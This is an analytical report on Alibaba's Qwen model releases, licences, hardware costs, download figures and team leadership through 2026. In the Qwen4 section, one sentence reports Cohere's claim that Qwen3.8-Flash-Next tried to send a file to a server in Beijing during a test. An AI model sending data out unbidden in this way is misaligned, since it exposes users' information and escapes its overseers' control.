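Before the November model, Alibaba had published the weights of only one Max model, the one from August. Qwen's page for the August weights describes them as the first Max-class model in an open release. Alibaba Cloud's price list includes API versions of Qwen-Max going back to April 2024, among them Qwen2.5-Max from January 2025. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the November model with "earlier Qwen flagships", which wrongly implies that Alibaba had normally published them.

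Alibaba had already kept the weights of older Max models private before it released Qwen3-Max, and it later released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with open weights from the start. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, was therefore wrong to call Qwen3-Max Alibaba's first major model without open weights and to write that every leading release since then had been available only through the API. Lin explained in February that Qwen3.5-Plus, the paid version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was the same model with a longer context (the amount of text it can process at once), web search and a tool for running code.

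When Lin left, Alibaba had just published a large model and was selling a more convenient version of it. It had also kept its Max models private for about two years, including while Lin was technical lead.

### The closed models of spring 2026

About four weeks after Lin's post, Alibaba released three API-only models in three days: an image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. According to Jordamøn, the company said it would continue to offer open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable versions for paying customers. Within weeks, it published open Qwen3.6 models with 35 and 27 billion parameters, but no open Qwen3.6 successor to the 397-billion-parameter model.

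In May, Alibaba also kept Qwen3.7-Max private. DeepLearning.AI, an American company that teaches AI courses, noted in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* that this had been normal for top-tier Qwen models since late 2025. Still, at the end of May there was good support for one of the fears, that Alibaba would publish only small models.

For many developers this was hardly a loss, but people who wanted to run the best Qwen model on their own servers lost out. Alibaba claimed that Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding test, and Willison noted that its files took up 55.6 gigabytes, compared with 807 for the older model. He also quoted Georgi Gerganov, who created a popular program for running models on personal computers and used the 27-billion-parameter model almost daily for small coding tasks.

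The closed Qwen models came soon after the departures, but Lin's absence is unlikely to explain the whole change. Alibaba was also closing its Wan video models, which came from a team he did not run. It had published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, then offered 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as paid services. More than 100 developers backed a GitHub request asking whether it would release the weights of version 2.5, but it had not done so by April.

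Revenue better explains why Alibaba would keep its best models closed. That spring, Alibaba Cloud reported that Eddie Wu expected its model and application services to reach annual recurring revenue of more than 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter. The more Alibaba earns from its models, the more it has to lose by giving the best ones away.

### Qwen3.8 and the return to open flagships

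Alibaba then changed course. By 20 July it had previewed a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters and claimed that only Anthropic's Fable 5 was better. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company had shown neither test results nor weights. Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max on its API on 3 August. Quartz (2026) reported that the weights would follow the next week, and Alibaba released them on 12 August.

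Willison called this a reversal of the decision on Qwen3.7-Max. He relayed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's theory that a recent speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source might have influenced Alibaba. Competition could also explain the reversal, and neither explanation depends on who led the Qwen team. Moonshot AI had promised in July to publish its even larger Kimi K3, and did so before the end of the month. Recode China AI had described this kind of competitive pressure in March as a check on companies closing their models.

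Investors apparently did not mind the release, which Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) linked to a 7 percent rise in Alibaba's Hong Kong shares. That figure isn't adjusted for the overall market's movement, so it warrants the same caution as the March falls, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders wanted the weights kept private.

Alibaba held back some features from the downloadable model, which handles only text and always reasons at length before answering. The paid Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step and has built-in tools. It takes in a million tokens by default, compared with 262,144 for the open version, though users can extend the open version's limit. Alibaba was already selling a better-equipped version in February, but the open Qwen3.5 flagship could process images.

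### The new licences

The August flagship has its own licence, which DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* likens to the MIT licence, a short text that allows almost any use. Alibaba added two conditions:

- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.
- A company that sells access to the model, or sells a coding or office assistant based on it, needs a separate licence if it has more than $50 million in revenue over any 12 months in a row.

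eWeek and Forkast also report the $50 million limit, and both describe it as a limit on aggregate revenue. On that reading the company's whole income counts, not just what it earns from Qwen, so a giant cloud company would need permission before selling its first token.

eWeek thought the licence would ensure that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll". This is too strong. A bank with billions in revenue could run the model for its own staff and never pay Alibaba, because it is not in either of the two businesses.

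Two weeks later Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under stricter terms. The Qwen Community License 1.0 has the same rule about displaying the name, with the same thresholds, but no $50 million allowance. Hosting and work-assistant companies of any size must get a licence from Qwen before any commercial use other than internal use.

The licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to run or further train a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Passing requests on to someone else's servers does not count, so OpenRouter could still do that. An "AI Work Assistant" is a standalone product mainly for coding or office work, and the licence gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translators and other single-purpose tools are exempt, as are assistants for other fields and assistants that are just one feature of a product with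 another purpose.

Alibaba restricts its direct competitors and almost no one else. Those competitors also did the most to spread Qwen. Hyperbolic Labs, for example, would need a licence to sell access to Flash-Next.

The requirement could cover more companies because it applies if the user "or any of its affiliates" runs such a business, and the licence never defines an affiliate. A games studio partly owned by a cloud company, for instance, might have to ask a lawyer before using Flash-Next in a game. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, noticed the same gap in a Zhipu licence and thought the uncertainty would discourage people from using Zhipu's model.

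### Three users compared

Suppose three users want a Qwen model: a university researcher, a software firm with $30 million in yearly revenue that sells a coding assistant, and a hosting company with $400 million in yearly revenue, all from selling access to models.

| User | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) | Qwen3.8-Max licence (2.4T model) | Community License (Flash-Next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | May run, alter and share it | Same | Same |
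| Software firm | May sell its assistant freely | Free until revenue passes $50 million | Needs a licence before selling |
| Hosting company | May sell access freely | Needs a licence and must display the name | Needs a licence and must display the name |

All three must keep the copyright and licence notices when they pass on the model. The hosting company must display the name because its service brings in about $33 million a month, over the $20 million limit.

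The software firm is in the most awkward position. If its revenue grows by 20 percent a year, it will pass $50 million in the third year. By then it will have adapted its product to the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and Alibaba can set a price knowing how much work switching would take. A cautious firm would negotiate early or build on the Apache-licensed model instead. If the firm sold accounting software with a built-in assistant, the Community License would probably exempt it altogether.

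Kimi K3 provides some evidence of how hosts respond to terms like these. Moonshot's licence for the model has a similar clause with a lower limit, $20 million. Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights, so the clause had not stopped hosting. But most charged the same as Moonshot instead of undercutting it. A licence fee may be the reason, but so could the cost of running such a large model.

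### Who can run the large model

Few people can use the 2.4-trillion-parameter model on their own hardware, whatever the licence allows. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 4.8 terabytes, six times as much as the largest Qwen3.5 model. Only 95 billion parameters are active for each token, which saves computation but does not save memory in the same way, because the model uses different parameters for different tokens and needs quick access to all 2.4 trillion.

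Even when compressed, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is too large for a normal office to run. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) stores most parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed by a factor of about 2.5, to roughly 1.9 terabytes. Under NVIDIA's instructions, it still runs across eight data-centre processors. By comparison, the compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B that Willison tried at home was 16.8 gigabytes.

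Enthusiasts can sometimes get around the memory limit. In March, Dan Woods ran the largest Qwen3.5 model on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as they were needed, at about 5.5 tokens a second. The new model has more than five times as many active parameters, so the same method would probably give about one token a second, which is too slow for a model that writes out long reasoning before every answer.

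Renting the hardware is cheaper than using Alibaba's API only for heavy users. If each of the eight processors cost $5 an hour, a price assumed for illustration, running them all year would cost about $350,000. At Alibaba's API price of $2 per million input tokens, that would buy 175 billion tokens, or 480 million a day. Output tokens cost more, which lowers the break-even point, but a mid-sized firm would still need to use the model heavily to save money by running its own copy.

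It could also do so for other reasons, such as keeping its data private. For most small users, however, publishing this model mattered indirectly, because other companies could host it and researchers with access to large computers could study it. Flash-Next is far more practical to run. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* puts its files at about 360 gigabytes, but Willison ran compressed versions of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes on a small desktop computer made for AI work.

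Alibaba may have given the smaller model, Flash-Next, the stricter licence to protect its API income. Flash-Next is the greater threat to that income if a host can offer nearly the same quality on much cheaper hardware. In Alibaba's own coding tests, Flash-Next scored 58.7 on DeepSWE 1.1, against 56.6 for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. On SWE-bench Pro, the larger model scored 67.7 and Flash-Next scored 62.5. Alibaba has not given this as its reason, and the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

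### Qwen4

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and fully launched the model on 16 November. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch post, reported that the post did not mention weights for the Max model, only a plan to open smaller ones. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* (2026; roughly, "Alibaba officially releases Qwen4") also reported that small and mid-sized models would follow.

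The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed within three weeks. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), it accepts text, images and video, takes in more than a million tokens without any extension, and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Developers can run it at home, and it gives them two features that Alibaba had kept out of the open 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

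Safety may have contributed to Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max private. Stan reports that Alibaba had removed training data that could improve the model's hacking skills and had added training against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere, which sells competing models, had said that Flash-Next tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still correct it after release, which it cannot do with copies that people have downloaded. But Alibaba did not give safety as its reason, and its wish to sell access is enough to explain the decision.

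### Which kinds of retreat happened

Alibaba clearly did not stop publishing weights. The longest it went without adding to its main open models was less than four months.

Between 4 March and 12 August, Alibaba published only small open models in its main Qwen series. The largest had 35 billion parameters, compared with 397 billion in February. The August flagship ended that period, though Qwen4 may have begun another period of small open releases. The August weights are still available, and they are much better than Qwen3.7-Max, the model Alibaba was selling in May. Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6 on DeepSWE 1.1, well under half of its successor's score.

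There is little sign that Alibaba delayed its open releases to protect its sales. In February it published the weights of its main Qwen3.5 model on the day it began selling the hosted version. In August users waited for the weights until nine days after the API launch, a little over three weeks after the preview. Two releases are too few to show a trend, and nine days is too short to protect much income. Alibaba promised no weights for Qwen4-Max, so it counts as a private model rather than a late release.

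The clearest change is in the licences. Alibaba published its earlier 2026 models under Apache 2.0 but put commercial restrictions on the two largest models it opened after March. But Brand and Lambert recall that a large Qwen2.5 model, released while Lin was still at Alibaba, also had a custom licence.

Other Chinese companies made similar changes in the same months. Moonshot began to require agreements with large hosts, and MiniMax began to require them above a revenue limit. Zhipu replaced the MIT licence with one that requires a security review for hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue. Google and Meta, however, moved to Apache 2.0. The Chinese companies had the strongest open models, so they could expect users to accept conditions. Google and Meta needed to win users back. That reasoning would apply to Alibaba even if Lin had stayed.

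### Whether releases slowed down

Alibaba's release dates show no sign of the six-month to one-year delay that the unnamed investor who spoke to 36Kr had expected if the group left. Alibaba published its next open model 45 days after the last Qwen3.5 release. The longest gap on Qwen's list after March was 112 days, from 22 April to 12 August, compared with a gap of 158 days before March, between Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5.

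The time the team took to turn a trial design into a new generation is a better measure of progress than the number of releases, because a company can publish several minor updates while its main project falls behind. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 both built on the Qwen3.5 design. Qwen3.5 itself came out 158 days after its trial run, Qwen3-Next. Qwen4-Max came out 82 days after Flash-Next, the preview of Qwen4, and the first open Qwen4 model came out about 100 days after Flash-Next.

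By this measure the team was faster after Lin left. That does not show that his departure helped, because Alibaba chooses when to publish a preview and may have shown Flash-Next at a later stage of the work. The team may also have had more computing power by then. But a six-month delay is hard to believe, because without it Qwen4-Max would have appeared in mid-May, only three months after Qwen3.5.

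Lost quality is harder to rule out, because a team under pressure can meet its dates with a weaker model.

### How Qwen compared with its rivals

Qwen remained very strong among models that fit on a personal computer. In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Willison noted that this was one point behind two open-weight rivals, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. He called Qwen3.8-27B "a truly astonishing model", though he found that by default it spent far too long thinking.

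Brand and Lambert judged in September that the large open model was behind other models of its size. Alibaba reported that it scored 86.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, but NVIDIA measured 76.0 for the uncompressed weights.

The difference probably comes from the software around the model. Alibaba ran the model in Claude Code, a coding program, for up to five hours per task, and NVIDIA's setup may have been more limited. On a test of graduate-level science questions, where such software matters less, the two companies got almost the same score, about 92.6. This suggests that the published weights are as capable as the model Alibaba tested, but that users are unlikely to match Alibaba's best results without a similar setup.

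In November, Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with several competitors on 16 tests, and Qwen4-Max came first in four. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba published these figures itself, so they are unlikely to be biased against Qwen. According to Willison, Moonshot had also promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. A developer looking for the most powerful downloadable model late in the year therefore had good reason to look at Moonshot before Qwen.

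Qwen was in a similar position in March, when its small models already compared better with their rivals than its largest model did, and the departures did not visibly change this.

### What Lin's team might have done

None of this shows what would have happened if Lin and his colleagues had stayed, partly because the models released after they left still drew on their work. This was true of the spring releases and also of the August flagship, which used their design. According to vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running the model, 69 of the flagship's 92 layers use linear attention and 23 use full attention, the same three-to-one mix as in the small Qwen3.5 models. Qwen4 is the first generation with a substantially new design, and outsiders don't know when work on it began.

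Alibaba's circumstances also changed between March and December, as its income from models grew, Moonshot published a very large competing model, and Xi spoke in favour of openness. Lin would have faced the same pressures if he had stayed. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are the closest thing to a control group, and comparing Alibaba with them suggests that stricter licences would probably have come anyway. The comparison cannot show whether Alibaba would have chosen the same limits under Lin, or whether Qwen4 would have been better.

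Lin's record also doesn't show whether Alibaba would have published the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November flagship, if he had stayed. He argued for open weights, but the company kept Qwen3-Max private while he was technical lead.

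## Whether developers and staff stayed with Qwen

As far as public data show, developers did not abandon Qwen after March. They downloaded its models far more often in September 2026 than a year earlier and kept publishing modified versions at a steady pace. No other senior researcher is known to have left the team. But download totals would probably have stayed high for months even if developers had begun to switch, and nobody outside Alibaba can count its junior staff.

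### Three billion downloads

The most quoted figure comes from an email that Alibaba sent to reporters in August. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, put Qwen at more than 3 billion downloads in the past six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These numbers don't belong together. Alibaba supplied its own, while the other two came from a report that Hugging Face published on 14 August about activity on its own site. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* pointed out that Hugging Face had a lower count for Qwen too:

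| | Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen (Hugging Face) | Google (Hugging Face) | Meta (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | over 3 billion | 2,045 million in 2026 | 418 million | 227 million |
| Derivative models | over 300,000 | 151,448 | 82,506 | about 58,000 |

According to Hugging Face's figures, Qwen had about five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta, a smaller lead than Alibaba's figure suggests.

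The "six months" is probably a mistake as well. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total for all platforms, including Alibaba's ModelScope. A cumulative total also fits the other download counts better. Recode China AI put Qwen at 700 million Hugging Face downloads by January. Adding 2,045 million gives about 2.75 billion, and ModelScope downloads could account for the rest. To reach 3 billion in six months, Qwen would have needed more than 1.3 billion downloads outside Hugging Face, nearly as many as on it.

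Hugging Face's total also includes the two months before Lin resigned. If downloads were spread evenly from January to mid-August, about 1.5 billion came after 4 March.

Downloads seem to have kept growing after that. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) estimates that Qwen's share of language-model downloads on Hugging Face rose from 29 percent in September 2025 to 51 percent in September 2026, while total downloads grew 2.8-fold. That would mean Qwen's downloads grew nearly fivefold. The site is machine-written, so its figures need checking. They imply about 280 million downloads from Qwen's own account in September 2026, not counting copies posted by others. That roughly agrees with Hugging Face's total, which works out to about 270 million a month.

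### What a download measures

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the server that hosts a model's files. Both people and programs can make these requests. Many software companies run automatic tests that download a small model whenever a programmer changes the code. If one firm's test runs 200 times a day (an invented figure), it adds 73,000 downloads a year, even if no customer uses Qwen. Another firm might download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer a million questions a day, which would count as one download. According to AI World, some people also download a model repeatedly just to raise its total.

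Small models benefit most from this, because they are quick to download and convenient for testing. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the August report, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in the site's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. In February, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as often as all the models Lambert and Brand tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

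A developer who lost interest in Qwen in March but left an old test running would therefore still have added to the August total.

Lambert and Brand defend download counts as a rough guide because the other usage data they examined show the same trends. That is reasonable for whole families of models over several years, but the counts can be very misleading for a single model. In early September, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, listed a preview of Tencent's Hy4 with only 6,400 downloads but 1.9 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, which made it one of the most heavily used models on the service.

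### Old models and new ones

Most of Qwen's downloads are of models that Lin's team finished well before he left. On 23 May Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. Qwen's own models took 27 of the 70 places, with about 1.3 billion downloads in total. Only one of the 27, the largest Qwen3.5 model, dated from 2026, and it had 3.8 million downloads.

Those are lifetime totals, so a model released in February had little time to catch up, and developers rarely replace a small model that works. The AI Wire reports that no 2026 model from any company had reached Hugging Face's top 25 by downloads, and that 13 of those 25 dated from 2022.

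This makes the headline total a poor test of whether developers were leaving. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which looked at downloads in December, before the departures, said Qwen's lead "will take year(s) to unwind". If so, the total would have been high in August whatever developers thought of the team's new leaders.

A better test is to compare each new model with others of similar size at the same age. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth most popular model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth model had at that age. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days, while the tenth model in its class had about 1.5 million, which gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of about 4.1.

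| Model | Released | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 Feb | 4.22 | 10.72 | 10.10 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24 Feb | 10.44 | 12.13 | 8.01 | 8.75 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24 Feb | 7.38 | 4.92 | 7.27 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 March | 6.97 | 8.93 | 4.80 | 4.09 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 Aug | 4.09 | – | – | – |

The 30-day and 60-day scores, all from after Lin's resignation, are strong. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained relative to other models in its class between late March and late April. If the tributes had turned into a boycott, or if companies had become afraid to depend on Qwen, these scores should have dropped sharply. But people were still choosing models that Lin's team had made, so the scores are weak evidence of confidence in the team without him.

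Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is more useful for that, and it started more slowly. After a week it scored 4.09, compared with 7.38 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is almost the same size. Interest might have cooled, but the difference might also be due to the stricter licence, to Flash-Next being only an early preview of Qwen4, or to the quarterly updates that Lambert and Brand make to their reference figures. A score of 4.09 is still good. DeepSeek's experimental vision model from the same week scored 2.81, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, released the same day as Flash-Next, scored 4.94.

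The response to Qwen3.8-27B, however, suggests that the community had not lost interest. According to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) (roughly, "Hugging Face's latest report"), the model received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise of any model on the site. Likes indicate approval more than use, and The AI Wire notes that only one model is in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads.

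### What developers built next

Building a derivative takes more commitment than downloading a model, especially if it involves further training. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, with no obvious slump in March or April, according to the August report as quoted by Constellation Research. At that rate, they made between 27,000 and 31,000 from Lin's departure to the end of July.

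The pace held in the autumn. 凤凰网科技 reports that Hugging Face's next count was more than 170,000 derivatives. That is an average of at least 170 to 200 new ones a day since the summer, depending on when the two counts ended.

Hugging Face's own count only went up, and it stood at 151,448 in August. Lu's figure of over 200,000 in March and Morningstar's of more than 180,000 in November 2025 were higher, so they must use a broader definition or include other sites. Comparing them with Hugging Face's count would falsely suggest a heavy loss.

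Derivative counts are also an imperfect measure of whether developers stayed with Qwen. The August report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Most of these are repackaged copies that nobody has trained further. If Hugging Face includes them in its total, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand leave them out. A derivative of Qwen2.5 made in July also counts the same as one of Qwen3.6, although only the second shows that someone tried a newer model.

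Qwen's share of new derivatives could also fall while their number held steady. If developers published twice as many derivatives of all models in July as in January, a steady 200 a day for Qwen would mean its share had halved. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives, counting only those based on recent models, would therefore best show whether developers were leaving. In February, Lambert and Brand put its share at 69 percent, counting derivatives of old and new models together. A fall to 50 percent by the end of the year would be a serious warning, even if the total were still rising.

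Developers have practical reasons to stay with Qwen. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, points out that a model family with many sizes lets them move from a small model on their own machine to a large hosted one without switching to another company's. Switching also takes work, so even a developer who was upset about Lin's departure might have waited until a rival's model was clearly better.

Qwen looks weaker among people who use models through other companies' servers. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (roughly, "41 percent! China's open models pass America's in downloads"), 龙 reported in mid-2026 that the six most popular models on OpenRouter came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. But Qwen had also been missing from the top five in February, while Lin was still in charge, so his departure can't have been the original cause of its absence.

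American companies were also trying to win developers back. By the autumn count, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million, according to 凤凰网科技. Qwen3.5-4B had reached 2.4 million in its first month. The two American models are larger, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them, but neither was close to displacing Qwen.

### Where the researchers went

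Of the senior people who left Qwen, Yu went to ByteDance, Hui was already at Meta, and Lin started his own company. Rivals including Google DeepMind and Zhipu's Tang Jie courted the team in March, but none of the three joined either company. Yu's move probably did Alibaba the most direct harm, because he took what he knew to its main domestic competitor.

China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Lin announced his Shanghai start-up, Pragmatik Labs, on 12 August, the same day Alibaba released the weights of its largest model. Company records show that he registered its main Chinese business on 13 May, ten weeks after resigning, and is its legal representative. The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) led the first funding round, and Tencent and the Shanghai Future Industry Fund also invested. China Daily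 did not give the size of the round, and the $5 billion valuation came three months later.

Pragmatik plans to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for computers and the physical world. China Daily reported no promise from the company to publish weights. Lin's record at Alibaba suggests that he would like to publish them, but his investors will want a return, and he now has to weigh the fees he would lose by doing so, as Alibaba's executives did. In August, developers who wanted to follow Lin had no Pragmatik model to download.

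His former colleagues couldn't join him at the new company until the middle of May, so the calm of March and April is weak evidence of their loyalty to Alibaba. China Daily named nobody else from Qwen at the company, which had ten shareholders.

No senior departures since those of early 2026 are publicly known, though others may have left without announcing it. Non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a time, give some of them a reason to keep quiet. A column in TMTPost repeats a claim that ByteDance paid compensation over such an agreement when it hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024. Someone who left Qwen in the spring under similar terms might not join a competitor until 2027.

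### Who ran Qwen after March

Qwen's leadership changed much more than the team's known membership. Zhou Jingren had temporarily taken over from Lin. In April, Alibaba made Li Feifei, a database specialist (not the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li), chief technology officer of its cloud division and left Zhou with only the model business. On 8 June it named Zhou chief scientist. That month it also merged his model business with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which reported directly to Eddie Wu.

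Four days after Zhou's appointment, a rumour spread that he had asked to resign. Alibaba called it "pure rumour" on 14 June and accused unnamed people of organising its spread.

The TMTPost columnist, whose pen name means roughly "AI Contrarian", did not quite believe the denial, arguing that two days of silence suggested negotiations behind the scenes and that Alibaba could not risk losing Zhou so soon after promoting him. The silence is poor evidence of negotiations because it lasted from Friday 12 June to Sunday 14 June, and a press office can take that long to answer a rumour over a weekend.

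The columnist is more convincing about Zhou's loss of power. He is said to have had an "upgrade-style demotion" since March, because his titles became grander as he moved further from budgets, products and the daily running of the models. The column also says that developers saw him as a sign that Alibaba had not given up on open models. The columnist could not know what authority Zhou kept in private, but the sequence of jobs fits the description. If he was as important to the open-source policy as Caixin's sources said, Qwen had lost two of its main advocates of openness from day-to-day management within about three months. Alibaba published flagship weights in August, which suggests that the policy did not depend on either of them.

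Liu Dayiheng became Qwen's new permanent leader in September. 杨 (2026), in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (roughly, "Liu Dayiheng reportedly to head Alibaba's Qwen models"), noticed that the programme for Alibaba's annual cloud conference listed him as head of the Qwen language-model project. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* confirmed the appointment with two employees.

Liu was the researcher who had questioned Wu at the emergency meeting in March. He joined Alibaba in 2021, a year after finishing his doctorate at Sichuan University, and is named on the technical reports for Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. 杨 cites LatePost as reporting that Liu ran pre-training when Lin left and was temporarily looking after post-training and coding. 36Kr described him in March as head of reinforcement learning. His duties may have changed within days of Lin's exit, or one of the reports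 may be wrong, but he was a senior insider by either account.

The last rumor of the year came in November, when an online account claimed that Zhou Hao, who had taken over post-training from Yu, had left. According to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026), the Qwen team denied this on 27 November and said it would sue. The team also pointed out that the article had used the wrong Chinese character in Zhou's name.

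This denial deserves more trust than most company statements because Zhou Hao could have contradicted it with a single post, and a court case would let the publisher produce its evidence. But it shows only that he was still there on 27 November.

It is unclear how Zhou Hao and Liu divide the work. TMTPost reported that Liu was in charge of pre-training, post-training and coding by June, but TechNode still called Zhou Hao the post-training chief in November. Zhou Hao may report to Liu. If so, Alibaba put a long-serving Qwen researcher above the outsider from Google, which is close to what developers wanted when they complained in March about an outsider replacing Lin.

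### Continuity or lasting instability

Liu's appointment is the best evidence for continuity. Alibaba chose someone who had worked on the models for years and whom colleagues had trusted to speak for them, rather than hiring a famous name from abroad or handing Qwen to another internal team. Qwen also kept releasing models while it had no permanent head, which suggests the people doing the work knew what to do.

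The length of the reorganisation is better evidence of lasting instability than the rumours are. The report of Liu's new job came 201 days after Lin's post, and in the first half of that period Qwen moved from Alibaba Cloud into Alibaba Token Hub and then into Token Foundry. The Information's two sources said that Liu's appointment had brought more clarity after several rounds of reorganisation, so employees had found the arrangements unclear. The sources' account counts for more than the columnist's theory because they worked there.

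The rumours add little evidence about whether staff stayed. Qwen had become famous, so any claim that one of its leaders had left was bound to attract readers. Alibaba's denials in June and November show that people were willing to believe such claims, but not that the team was breaking up.

The evidence is consistent with researchers mostly staying while their managers kept changing. That is better for Qwen, at least in the short run, than researchers leaving while managers stayed, because a new model depends more on the people who train it than on their division. Repeated reorganisations can still wear researchers down, and those who are tired of them may wait for a bonus or the end of a project before leaving. At the start of December, Liu had been in the job for little more than two months, which was too short to show whether he had ended the upheaval.

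Even an accurate list of resignations would need to be compared with normal turnover. If a team of 100 loses 15 percent of its members in an ordinary year (an assumed figure), about 11 people would leave between March and December without any crisis. Ten departures in that period would therefore not be alarming, though 25 would be.

Outsiders could roughly count who stayed by comparing the names listed in Qwen's technical reports, which would be better evidence than more rumours and denials. They could check how many of Qwen3's core contributors also appear on a report for Qwen4. The result would need checking against new employers' websites, because researchers can remain listed after they leave, and others may have moved to a different project inside Alibaba.
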